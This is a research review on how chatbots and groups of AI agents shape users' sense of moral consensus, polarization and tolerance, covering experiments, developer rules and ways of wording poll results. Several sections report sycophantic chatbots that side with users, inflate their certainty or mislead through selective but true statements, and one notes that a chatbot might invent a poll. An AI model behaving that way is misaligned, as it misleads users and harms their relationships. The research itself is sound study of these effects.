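A person can learn what a group of agents approves of without learning anything about human opinion. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, by the same five researchers as the study of one, three and five agents, shows why this difference matters. Participants discussed charity with five agents and could donate up to $5 of their payment to Save the Children. The agents were similar to some participants in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, and different from others.

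After the discussion, participants with similar agents perceived stronger descriptive and injunctive norms in favor of donating and reported more peer pressure. Their average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, while the average among participants with dissimilar agents rose from $0.16 to $0.38. Eight of the 13 participants with similar agents gave more than before, compared with four of the 16 with dissimilar agents.

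The researchers assigned the agents' identities at random, so the comparison is some evidence that people respond more to agents that resemble them. It does not show how much either group of agents raised perceived norms or donations, because every participant talked to agents before making the second decision. People might have given more simply because they had spent time thinking about children in need. With 29 participants, the size of the difference between the groups is also very uncertain.

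The questions about norms also concerned the group in the chat. A participant may have accurately reported that the five agents favored donating without changing any estimate of how many people donate. That estimate is the important one for a consensus statement, so the researchers would also have had to ask about people outside the chat.

The agents in these experiments agreed with one another except on three Heidelberg quiz questions, where the researchers split the bots to make them less predictable. A participant could be the only dissenter but could not join a majority against somebody else. Asch observed both situations. Participants felt warmly toward a partner who shared their answer, but a group of real participants laughed at a lone actor who gave wrong answers.

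Researchers could adapt this design by having three agents condemn animal testing and a fourth defend it. They could then ask participants whether they wanted the fourth agent in their next discussion. But people may exclude an AI agent more readily than a person, whose feelings they could hurt. A better test would ask participants to make a decision after the chat about a human stranger who shares the fourth agent's view.

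### How much it matters that the others are artificial

Participants followed the agents despite knowing that they were artificial. The Heidelberg instructions identified the bots, Song and colleagues told participants how many AI agents they would meet, and the donation study's questions referred to "the agents in my group". None of these experiments presented the same agents as human to other participants, so they don't show how much this knowledge weakens the agents' influence.

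Some participants may have forgotten that the "others" were bots. When the Heidelberg researchers later asked participants to describe the "others", about 90% did not refer to them as bots. In a game where participants could send up to ten tokens to a bot and hope for a return, 32% sent all ten. Some may instead have thought it too obvious to mention that the others were bots, or may have enjoyed treating them as people.

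*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) suggests that suspicion of AI agents may offer only limited protection from their influence, because a person could distrust each agent and still follow the group. In groups that mixed people with AI agents, participants were less likely to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, but more likely to adopt wording close to what the rest of the group used. As the share of agents rose, the agents' wording clustered more closely around the group's average, which strengthened the norm's influence.

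### From a visible majority to a reported one

A chatbot that says "most people think it is wrong" probably creates less pressure than a group of agents. The people it mentions are absent, so any pressure has to come from the user's expectations about later encounters. But the statement could be much more informative if it is based on a good survey of thousands of people, since three agents may only repeat the output of one model. The conclusion that agents create pressure without adding evidence therefore may not apply to consensus statements.

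Being told that others agree may still have some effect. In the study by Song and colleagues, the host agent told participants that the other agents all agreed with one another. One participant said this briefly made them feel "like an outsider", and another felt like "the odd one out". Both had already seen the agents agree, so we can't tell from their reactions what effect the statement would have had alone.

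PsyPost describes an experiment on consumer products in which participants read about a majority instead of seeing one. They chose, for example, between a green and a silver car, then read a sentence such as "79% of Trump supporters chose forest green". When the majority belonged to a group that included the participant, such as Americans, people felt an urge to move toward its choice. This setup is closer to a chatbot's remark, since nobody showed participants the majority or argued for its choice. But few people care much about the color of a hypothetical car, and people can feel an urge to switch without changing their minds.

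Researchers could show three groups the same chatbot answer about animal testing. The first group would see only the answer, the second would also see a consensus statement, and the third would instead see three more agents agree with the answer. Asking all three groups how many people they think object to the testing would show whether seeing a majority of agents agree changes beliefs about public opinion.

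## Experiments that measured attitudes to opponents after talking with a chatbot

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot's claims about moral consensus affect users' tolerance by changing what they think others believe. To test this, researchers would have to vary whether a chatbot says that most people hold a moral view, then measure both what users think others believe and how they treat people who reject that view. A few experiments share parts of this design.

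In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a chatbot talked with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. With one group, it emphasized community norms when explaining what was wrong with the comment. But it took those norms from the forum's rules, and a rule against insults doesn't show how many people hold a moral view. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* measured both perceived norms and behavior, but the behavior was giving to charity.

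Several other experiments measured how people felt about their opponents after talking with a chatbot. In some, the chatbot played a member of a political party, and in others it agreed or disagreed with the user. The experiments cover part of the fourth step of the chain, and a few also measured perceived norms, the second step.

### When a party member breaks the pattern

People usually expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when a chatbot defies this expectation. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue and described their position on it. They rated how much they agreed with a summary of that position, how much they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree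 with it, and how warmly they felt toward each party.

Participants then had a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. It spoke as a member of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them, which made four combinations. Afterward, participants rated the same things again.

Before the conversation, participants rated their own party at 74 out of 100 on average and the other party at 27, a gap of about 47. Kim and colleagues compared the other three groups with people who had met an agreeing member of their own party. Those who met an agreeing member of the other party had a gap 5.3 points smaller, mainly because they felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party. They also placed its position on the issue 11.3 points closer to their own.

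Those who met a member of their own party who disagreed with them also had a smaller gap, by 3.1 points, but for a different reason. They felt 2.3 points cooler toward their party and placed its position 5.4 points further from their own.

Participants' own opinions did not detectably change in either case, so perceived norms and feelings toward a group can both shift even when a person's view of the issue does not. The experiment can't show that the new perceived norm caused the new feelings, because the same conversation produced both.

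Telling users that they are in the majority is somewhat like agreeing with them from their own side. But the reported effects are all differences from the group that received such agreement, so they don't show whether the agreeing conversation widened the gap or the other conversations narrowed it.

The gap was also 3.0 points smaller among people whose chatbot played a member of the other party who disagreed with them. This effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The researchers had also told the chatbot to stay civil, which real opponents don't always do.

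At least four weeks later, 82% of the participants answered the questions again, and most of the effects had gone. The clearest remaining effect was that people who had talked with a dissenter from their own party still placed that party 3.9 points further from their own position. The supplement also describes some effects of the agreeing opponent as lasting, but they were not significant after correction for the number of tests. One short conversation with a dissenter may therefore leave people seeing their own side as divided even after their feelings have returned to normal.

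### Learning what the other side thinks

A chatbot that speaks as a typical Republican implies that its views are common among Republicans, so it can correct or distort users' sense of what Republicans believe. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested such chatbots in five studies with 3,960 American partisans.

In one study, 500 people estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' support. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican mildly supported them. Republicans' estimates of Democrats were much more accurate.

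Participants then spent ten minutes putting questions about environmental policy to a chatbot that represented the other party. Their estimates became 0.39 points more accurate, and they felt 4.3 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. Those whose estimates improved more also tended to warm more.

This study had no control group. Participants knew their task was to learn how the other party thinks, and some may have revised their answers because the researchers asked the same questions again. The correlation between accuracy and warmth doesn't show that better information caused the warmth, since people who enjoyed the conversation might have both listened more closely and felt friendlier.

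The chatbots exaggerated too. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08 on the six questions, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. Democrats' estimates still became more accurate because their original guesses were even further off. But a Democrat who had guessed 3.7 and then believed the chatbot would have become less accurate. A chatbot that overstates how many people condemn animal testing could likewise help users who had badly underestimated the number and mislead those who had it about right.

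The evidence on warmth comes from better experiments. In one, 679 Democrats talked with a Republican chatbot, talked with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or played Space Invaders. Afterward, those who had talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 in the cats-and-dogs group and 17.1 in the Space Invaders group. After exclusions, the Republican chatbot group had 198 people and the others had 244 and 237, so it may have lost some people who disliked the conversation. But a later experiment with 1,104 Democrats, which also measured warmth beforehand, found a similar advantage of 9.8 points over the cats-and-dogs conversation.

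A week later, that advantage had shrunk to 1.0 point, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined follow-ups of both experiments showed a small remaining effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

Another of the five studies measured behavior. After five minutes with a chatbot, 1,069 people chose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real member of the other party or reflecting on their own death, and then had to do what they had chosen. The conversation was chosen by 67% of those who had talked about immigration with a chatbot from the other party, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

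This choice is the closest any of these experiments came to a behavioral measure of social tolerance, but it is an easy test to pass. Someone who prefers three minutes with an opponent to thinking about death may still not want that opponent as a neighbor. People also find chatbot opponents easier to face than human ones. In a separate study of 608 people, participants found three minutes with a human opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of reflecting on death, compared with 5.1 minutes for a chatbot opponent.

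### A direct measure of intolerance

Chatbots that argue with users can also soften users' opinions. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found this in two experiments with 1,035 people, in which chatbots opposed the participants' most polarized political views. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) measured political intolerance directly in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*.

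In one study, 527 Americans either argued with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 or wrote an essay alone. Some participants defended their own view of a political issue, such as whether all voters should be able to vote by mail. Others played devil's advocate, so the chatbot defended the view they really held. The chatbot either debated to win or looked for common ground.

The main outcome was the gap between participants' opinions of their own side and of the opposing side. This gap shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more among people who had defended their own view than among those who had played devil's advocate. The result surprised the researchers, because classroom research suggests that playing devil's advocate makes people more open-minded. Hearing the other side's arguments from a chatbot seems to have helped more than inventing them. In a statistical analysis, changes of opinion on the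 issue accounted for only about 15% of the difference between the two groups, so people can come to think better of their opponents without moving much toward their position.

The comparison with the essays is weak because only 58 people wrote one. Among those who defended their own view, talking with the chatbot reduced the difference between the sides by 0.33 standard deviations more than writing an essay did (*p* = 0.058). The implied 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.67, so the chatbot's advantage could be large or nonexistent. Among devil's advocates, talking with the chatbot worked no better than writing an essay.

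Political intolerance fell slightly during the first session, both among people who defended their own view to the chatbot and among those who played devil's advocate. The drop was not noticeably larger than among the essay writers, and intolerance had returned to its earlier level by the start of the second session two weeks later.

Participants who defended their own view to the chatbot became less supportive of democratic norms than those who defended it in an essay, by 0.35 standard deviations, even though their opinion of the other side had improved most. This could well be a chance result, because few participants wrote essays and the study measured many outcomes, but liking opponents is still different from respecting democratic rules.

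Before the conversations, 40% of responses were already at the lowest possible intolerance score, which left little room to measure a decrease. This would be less of a problem in an experiment on consensus statements, which are suspected of increasing intolerance, because scores at the bottom of the scale can still rise.

### What warmth toward a party leaves out

The gap in warmth between parties can shrink because people feel colder toward their own party, even if they feel no warmer toward the other. For example, if a participant first rates their own party 74 and the other party 27, and later rates them 71 and 27, the gap has shrunk by 3 points. This is roughly what happened when Kim and colleagues' participants met a dissenter from their own party.

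That dissenter also most resembles the colleague who defends animal testing, since people meet most moral dissenters among their own friends, relatives and coworkers. The researchers asked how participants felt about each party, so the answers don't show how they felt about someone on their own side who disagreed with its position. On most moral questions, party ratings are a poor measure of how people feel about those who disagree with them. A person who defends animal testing may belong to either party, and someone who feels warmer toward Republicans in general could still want nothing to do with her.

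Warmth is an even poorer guide to political tolerance, because people can defend the rights of a group they dislike, and a conversation that makes them like the group more leaves them less to tolerate. Kim and colleagues detected no effect of their conversations on support for violence against the other party or for undemocratic practices, but average support started so low, rarely above 20 out of 100, that it had little room to fall. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, moral ratings likewise changed more consistently than punishment ratings.

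The link with social tolerance is more plausible, since people who feel warmer toward a group will probably be more willing to talk with its members. The choice between an opponent and a meditation on death supports this a little. But Lira Luttges and colleagues did not ask whether participants would accept a member of the other party as a friend, neighbor or relative.

These experiments also mostly tested ways of improving relations, whereas the worry about consensus statements is that they make relations worse, and results for one may not predict results for the other. A fair test would measure warmth toward people who defend animal testing, rather than toward a political party. If a consensus statement didn't change that warmth, it would be less likely to cause intolerance by making users dislike dissenters, though users might still criticize dissenters to look sincere to others.

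### Chatbots that take the user's side

A sycophantic chatbot can affect how people treat an opponent even if it never mentions what others think. The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the writer of every post selected, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

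The figure is striking because the models contradicted a known consensus. But the sample included only cases in which the user had lost the vote, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots wrongly side with users in general.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows the difference endorsement made on scales from 1 to 7.

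| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or AI label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar difference: 75% apologized or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after endorsement. Labeling the reply as human or AI did not change its effect on their judgments. Endorsement influenced participants more if they considered the adviser objective, meaning impartial. Believing that an adviser is impartial is different from believing that a moral question has one right answer.

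These outcomes are closer to how people treat a dissenter than feeling-thermometer ratings of a party are, because an apology affects another person directly and the other person in a quarrel usually disagrees with the user about who was wrong. But even tolerant people have little reason to apologize if they think they did nothing wrong, and the other person has a grievance rather than an unpopular opinion.

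Participants didn't know how the Reddit readers had voted, so the experiments varied whether the adviser agreed with the user but made no claim about what other people thought. Another version could add to some replies that most readers had sided with the user, and to others that most had sided with the other person. This would come close to a test of consensus statements.

The effects may extend beyond a single quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants in total. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships.

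*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that the researchers had told to validate or challenge their views. A control group talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones had the opposite effect.

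The third experiment separated facts from validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

A statement about moral consensus can be true but one-sided. Suppose 60% of people condemn animal testing, and a chatbot mentions this only to users who also condemn it. The chatbot says nothing false, and these users have little reason to check a claim they like from a source they consider fair.

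Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, use a mathematical model to explain how a sycophantic chatbot can raise people's certainty without bringing them closer to the truth. The basic problem is that a user may treat an echo as evidence. In an invented example, a user is 60% sure that most people condemn animal testing, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree if this is true as if it is false. After one agreeing reply, Bayes's rule gives

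(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4) = 0.75, or 75%.

A user who counts three agreeing replies as independent evidence would raise their estimate from 60% to about 92%. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its replies contain no information about public opinion, and the estimate should stay at 60%.

### Why one large experiment found less polarization

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that talking with a mildly sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, which included deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest money, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

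Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, this difference was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. They asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the difference to grow.

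On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favored the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. After conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot, users' choices were about as polarized as they were without any conversation.

These results seem to contradict those of Cheng and Rathje and their co-workers, but the three teams asked different questions.

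| Experiments | Subject | Main comparison for the sycophantic chatbot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A disapproving reply or chatbot | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political issues | A challenging chatbot, or talk about pets | Extremity and certainty of attitudes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | No conversation | Choices |

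Part of the conflict disappears when the same comparison is made in both studies. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that sycophancy pushes people toward their initial leaning. Choices made with their more sycophantic chatbot were 0.18 standard deviations more polarized than choices made with the ordinary one. Because some of their participants decided without a chatbot, they could also show that the ordinary chatbot was better than none. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. They also didn't test a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

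Without a group that received no advice, the experiment cannot separate the effect of endorsement from that of disapproval. Suppose people would rate themselves 4.5 out of 7 for being in the right without advice, 4.8 after endorsement and 3.8 after disapproval. The experiment would report an effect of one point, although endorsement raised the rating by only 0.3 and disapproval lowered it by 0.7.

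Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in prompts. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments affected political attitudes only when given special instructions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though with about 50 people per version the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The version told to put accuracy first was more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less confident.

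But the prompts can't fully explain the results. Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did, so its sycophancy wasn't exaggerated.

The subject of the conversation probably matters more. A chatbot that flatters someone who is choosing investments or estimating taxes can still supply facts and considerations they have overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments seldom addressed the other person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann found less polarization in moral tasks too, but deciding how much money to give a stranger doesn't involve an opponent or threaten anyone's political identity. They accept that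 sycophancy could do more harm where identity is at stake.

The same conversation can also appear to moderate people's views or harden them, depending on which outcome is measured. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot moved choices toward the middle, but it also made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well. Someone who is very confident in a moderate position may still think that anyone who disagrees must be mistaken. An experiment on tolerance should therefore measure how certain people are separately from how extreme their positions are.

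Conlon and Schwardmann also measured something close to a perceived norm. After most decisions, participants guessed what share of the others had chosen above a threshold, and could earn a bonus if one randomly selected guess was within five percentage points of the true share. Talking with the ordinary chatbot brought the guesses of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.11 standard deviations closer together. If people expect others to lean the way they do, as in the false consensus effect, the conversation seems to have weakened that expectation.

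Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants took the chatbot's advice as information about what others would choose. Participants may instead have kept projecting their own choices onto others, so their guesses converged because their choices had. A test could separate these explanations by having the chatbot report what most participants chose, without giving any advice. Participants could then divide money with someone who had chosen differently, which would show whether their new estimate of others' choices affected how they treated that person.

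## Ways for a chatbot to report agreement and disagreement

A chatbot can describe the same poll in ways that leave users with very different ideas of what others think. Developers have some control over these descriptions because they write rules for how their models should answer moral questions. No experiment appears to have compared several wordings of a consensus statement and then measured both perceived norms and tolerance. Predictions about how wording affects them therefore have to combine studies that each cover only part of the process.

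### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the company's public rules for its models. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, a model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But it should clearly state that "fundamental human rights violations", such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. These rules date from October 2025. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't concern moral questions.

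OpenAI's rules include social norms in the context a model should give, which invites statements about consensus, but they don't specify how to word those statements. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The unacceptable answer begins by saying that adoption is "often considered the better choice". OpenAI objects to the moralistic tone, but not to the vague claim about what people think. The acceptable answer lists the advantages of each option and doesn't mention public opinion.

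Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, separates settled from contested questions by how far people agree, whereas OpenAI separates them by subject. On political and social topics, Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

The two tests can give different results. About nine in ten Americans tell the polling company Gallup that extramarital affairs are morally wrong. Despite this apparent consensus, a model following OpenAI's rules would generally not take a stance, because affairs aren't a human rights violation. A test based only on agreement would have treated slavery as a contested question in the United States of 1850. Anthropic doesn't rely on agreement alone, since it also wants Claude to use its own ethical judgment. But Claude still has to estimate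 how much people agree, and chatbots' estimates of public opinion are often wrong. Anthropic's constitution also doesn't specify whose agreement counts or how much agreement makes a consensus.

Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". If 53% of people hold a view, "most people think so" is true but could easily break this rule. Anthropic also warns that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society. The constitution counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest, so avoiding the subject does not solve the problem.

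OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to differ on how much space each side should get. OpenAI tells its models to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing political viewpoints "with equal depth". If 90% of people hold a view, OpenAI's rule could give that side nine sentences out of ten, while equal depth would give it five. Users who judge a view's popularity by the space it gets would be roughly right about the first answer but would underestimate the majority in the second. But on a moral question there may be little agreement about what counts as evidence, so under OpenAI's rule popularity could decide how much space each side gets.

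These rules describe what the companies want, but not how often the models comply. Businesses that build products on the models can also change some of the defaults. Anthropic, for example, lets them turn off balanced answers for debate practice.

### Five replies to one question

In May 2024, Gallup asked about 1,000 US adults whether doctor-assisted suicide was morally acceptable. Fifty-three percent said it was and 40% said it was morally wrong. In the same survey, 71% thought the law should allow doctors to end the life of an incurably ill patient painlessly if the patient and family ask. An accurate report of public opinion therefore depends on whether the user wants to know about morality or the law.

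Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether doctor-assisted suicide is wrong. The table shows five ways it could describe what others think.

| Type of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare majority | Most people think it is morally acceptable. |
| Percentage | In a Gallup poll in May 2024, 53% of US adults called it morally acceptable. |
| Full split | In a Gallup poll in May 2024, 53% of US adults called it morally acceptable and 40% called it morally wrong. The rest said it depends or had no opinion. |
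| Reasons | Supporters argue that dying people should be able to decide when their suffering ends. Opponents argue that doctors should never help to end a life, and that ill or disabled people could feel pressure to die. |
| Percentage and rights | In a Gallup poll in May 2024, 53% of US adults called it morally acceptable. In a 2015 Pew survey, 77% of Americans said others should be free to make public statements that offend their religion or beliefs. |

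A chatbot that says only that "most" people hold a view will probably make users overestimate agreement. The linguist Stephanie Solt found in a large collection of American texts that writers tend to use "more than half" for shares a little above 50% and "most" for larger ones. A user who takes "most" to mean 80% will expect no more than two in ten people to think assisted suicide is wrong, when four in ten people in the poll thought so.

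This reply also carries the greatest risk for tolerance, particularly among users who already find assisted suicide acceptable. Apparent agreement can make a moral belief seem more objective. Few of Goodwin and Darley's participants thought there could be a correct answer about assisted death, so perceived objectivity could rise considerably. The evidence that seeing a belief as more objective makes people treat dissenters worse is mostly correlational.

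Reporting the percentage should move both high and low estimates toward 53%. Precise figures can change what people believe about others, as they did among the married men in Saudi Arabia. Someone who thought 80% of Americans accepted assisted suicide would learn that dissent is common, and might become more tolerant. Someone who accepts it but thought only 30% of others did would learn that they are in the majority, but the effect on how they see opponents is less predictable. The figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the poll can't quite establish that a majority accepts assisted suicide.

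Reporting the full split should affect the user's estimate in much the same way, but it also shows that some people disagree. If Schroeder and Prentice are right, seeing this dissent should weaken the norm. Panizza and colleagues' results suggest that it could also make users more lenient. Of the replies that report a poll, this one therefore seems most likely to protect tolerance. A lopsided split could undo that benefit, since reporting that opinion is divided 97% to 3% could make the 3% look like cranks.

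### Giving the other side's reasons

A list of reasons shows the user why someone might disagree, but not how many people do. *Cross-cutting Social Networks* (2002), by the political scientist Diana Mutz, provides the standard evidence that knowing the reasons for opposing views matters for tolerance. In a national survey of Americans, people who discussed politics with those they disagreed with could give more reasons for opposing views, and people who could give more of these reasons were more politically tolerant.

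Tolerant people may be more willing to keep friends who disagree with them, so Mutz also ran a laboratory experiment. She exposed some participants to political views they rejected and others to views they shared. Hearing opposing views increased tolerance mainly among people who were already good at taking someone else's perspective. A chatbot's summary of the case against assisted suicide may therefore be least effective for the users who need it most, those who struggle to see other perspectives.

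Another limitation of the survey as a guide to chatbots is that respondents heard opposing arguments from people they knew, and friendship with an opponent may itself promote tolerance. Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that arguing with a chatbot can still improve people's opinion of the other side, but they found little effect on political intolerance. Their participants also spent much longer doing so than it takes to read two sentences.

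Giving reasons for each side can also distort people's perception of norms. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler showed participants how many experts on a panel had taken each side of various economic questions. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants were worse than those who saw only the numbers at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided.

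Presenting two equally long arguments about assisted suicide gives readers a roughly accurate impression of how divided opinion is. The same format is more misleading on a lopsided question, and adding a percentage may not fully correct the impression. Koehler's participants judged expert opinion on economics, so the effect could be weaker for public opinion on a familiar moral issue.

### Reporting support for dissenters' rights

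Ordinary consensus statements leave out how most people think dissenters should be treated. The reply that mentions both a percentage and rights addresses this gap. The 12-country European survey linked norms of inclusivity to tolerance, but it could not show which caused the other.

Experiments on political violence provide better evidence. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how much the other side supported violence against them. Participants who learned the true level became less supportive of violence themselves, and remained so about a month later. This shows that learning how others think opponents should be treated can change people's own views on the matter. But these participants began with a frightening misconception about the other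 party. A chatbot user who already assumes that most people support free speech would learn little from being told so.

The rights figure could also backfire. A user who thought 95% of Americans would let others offend their beliefs would learn that only 77% would, and might conclude that intolerance is more acceptable than they had thought. The figure is also old and general. A chatbot would rarely find a poll on a specific question, such as whether people would let opponents of assisted suicide speak, and it might invent one, which would be worse than giving none.

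The evidence does not justify a firm ranking of all five replies. The full split is the most informative brief report, and adding a short reason for each side would probably help users understand dissenters. The rights figure is promising but needs separate testing.

### Consensus among experts

Researchers have done much more work on telling people that scientists agree. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on such messages about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised participants' estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and moved their own factual beliefs toward the scientific position by 0.12.

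In other words, beliefs moved about a fifth as far as perceived consensus. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised perceived consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. It did not directly increase support for public action.

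These studies cover the effect of consensus messages on beliefs well, though the messages reported agreement among scientists rather than the public. They suggest that short messages change how much agreement people perceive, and that people's own views shift in the same direction but by less. The studies generally did not measure how participants treated people who rejected the science, so they can't show whether consensus messages make people less tolerant.

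The effect of a chatbot's message may also depend on what the user already believes. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults evaluate claims about climate change with ChatGPT. Credibility ratings were higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus more strongly. The study compared people with different prior beliefs and did not vary those beliefs, but the result fits the idea that a consensus message is least persuasive to people whose beliefs are furthest from the consensus.

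Agreement among climate scientists is evidence about the climate because they have relevant training and can test their ideas against measurements. A public majority on a moral question is not the same kind of evidence, even if the question has a right answer. The Gallup poll, for example, does not provide such evidence about whether assisted suicide is morally acceptable.

Suppose 530 people call it acceptable and 400 call it wrong, that one side is right, and that everyone judges independently with a 51% chance of being right. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that assisted suicide is acceptable are now

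(0.51 / 0.49)^(530 − 400) ≈ 181 to 1.

If each person has a 51% chance of being right about a moral question, even a fairly close poll can imply a probability above 99% that the majority is right. But if each person has a 49% chance, the same poll makes the odds 181 to 1 against the majority. The conclusion depends on whether people are slightly better or slightly worse than chance at this question, which nobody can check without already knowing the answer. The calculation also assumes that people judge independently, but they learn their moral views from families, churches and one another.

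We can compare climate scientists' past predictions with later temperatures, but we have no comparable way to identify moral experts, and philosophers disagree about whether any exist. A chatbot would therefore mislead its users if it treated "most scientists think" and "most people think" as the same kind of support, even if both statements were true. The effect sizes for scientific messages may also overstate the effects of moral ones, because users have better reasons to defer to scientists.

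### Three kinds of pluralism

Some AI researchers want to design models that reflect disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. On assisted suicide, such a model might give the arguments of supporters, opponents and people who would allow it only for the terminally ill. The reply that lists reasons is a short version of this. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and users may not learn how many people agree with each one.

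A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a particular perspective on request. A user could ask how a Catholic bioethicist or a disability rights campaigner would see assisted suicide. This could help users learn their opponents' reasons, as in Mutz's research. But if the model automatically adopts the user's own perspective, that is a form of sycophancy.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. If asked about assisted suicide 100 times, it would call the practice acceptable about 53 times and wrong about 40 times. That is useful for simulating a survey, but a user who asks once gets only one answer and would not learn that opinion is divided. For consensus statements, a model that reports the distribution is better.

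Sorensen and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions and behave acceptably tended to make the models' answers less similar to the distribution of human answers. The models were giving their own answers, so this doesn't show that trained models report other people's opinions less accurately. Gong and colleagues found that a model estimated public opinion better when asked for percentages, which suggests that matching the distribution of human answers and reporting it are separate abilities.

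In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) later tested Overton pluralism by asking 1,209 Americans to judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers grouped people with similar views and calculated the share of viewpoints each model covered. On average, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean every viewpoint was represented.

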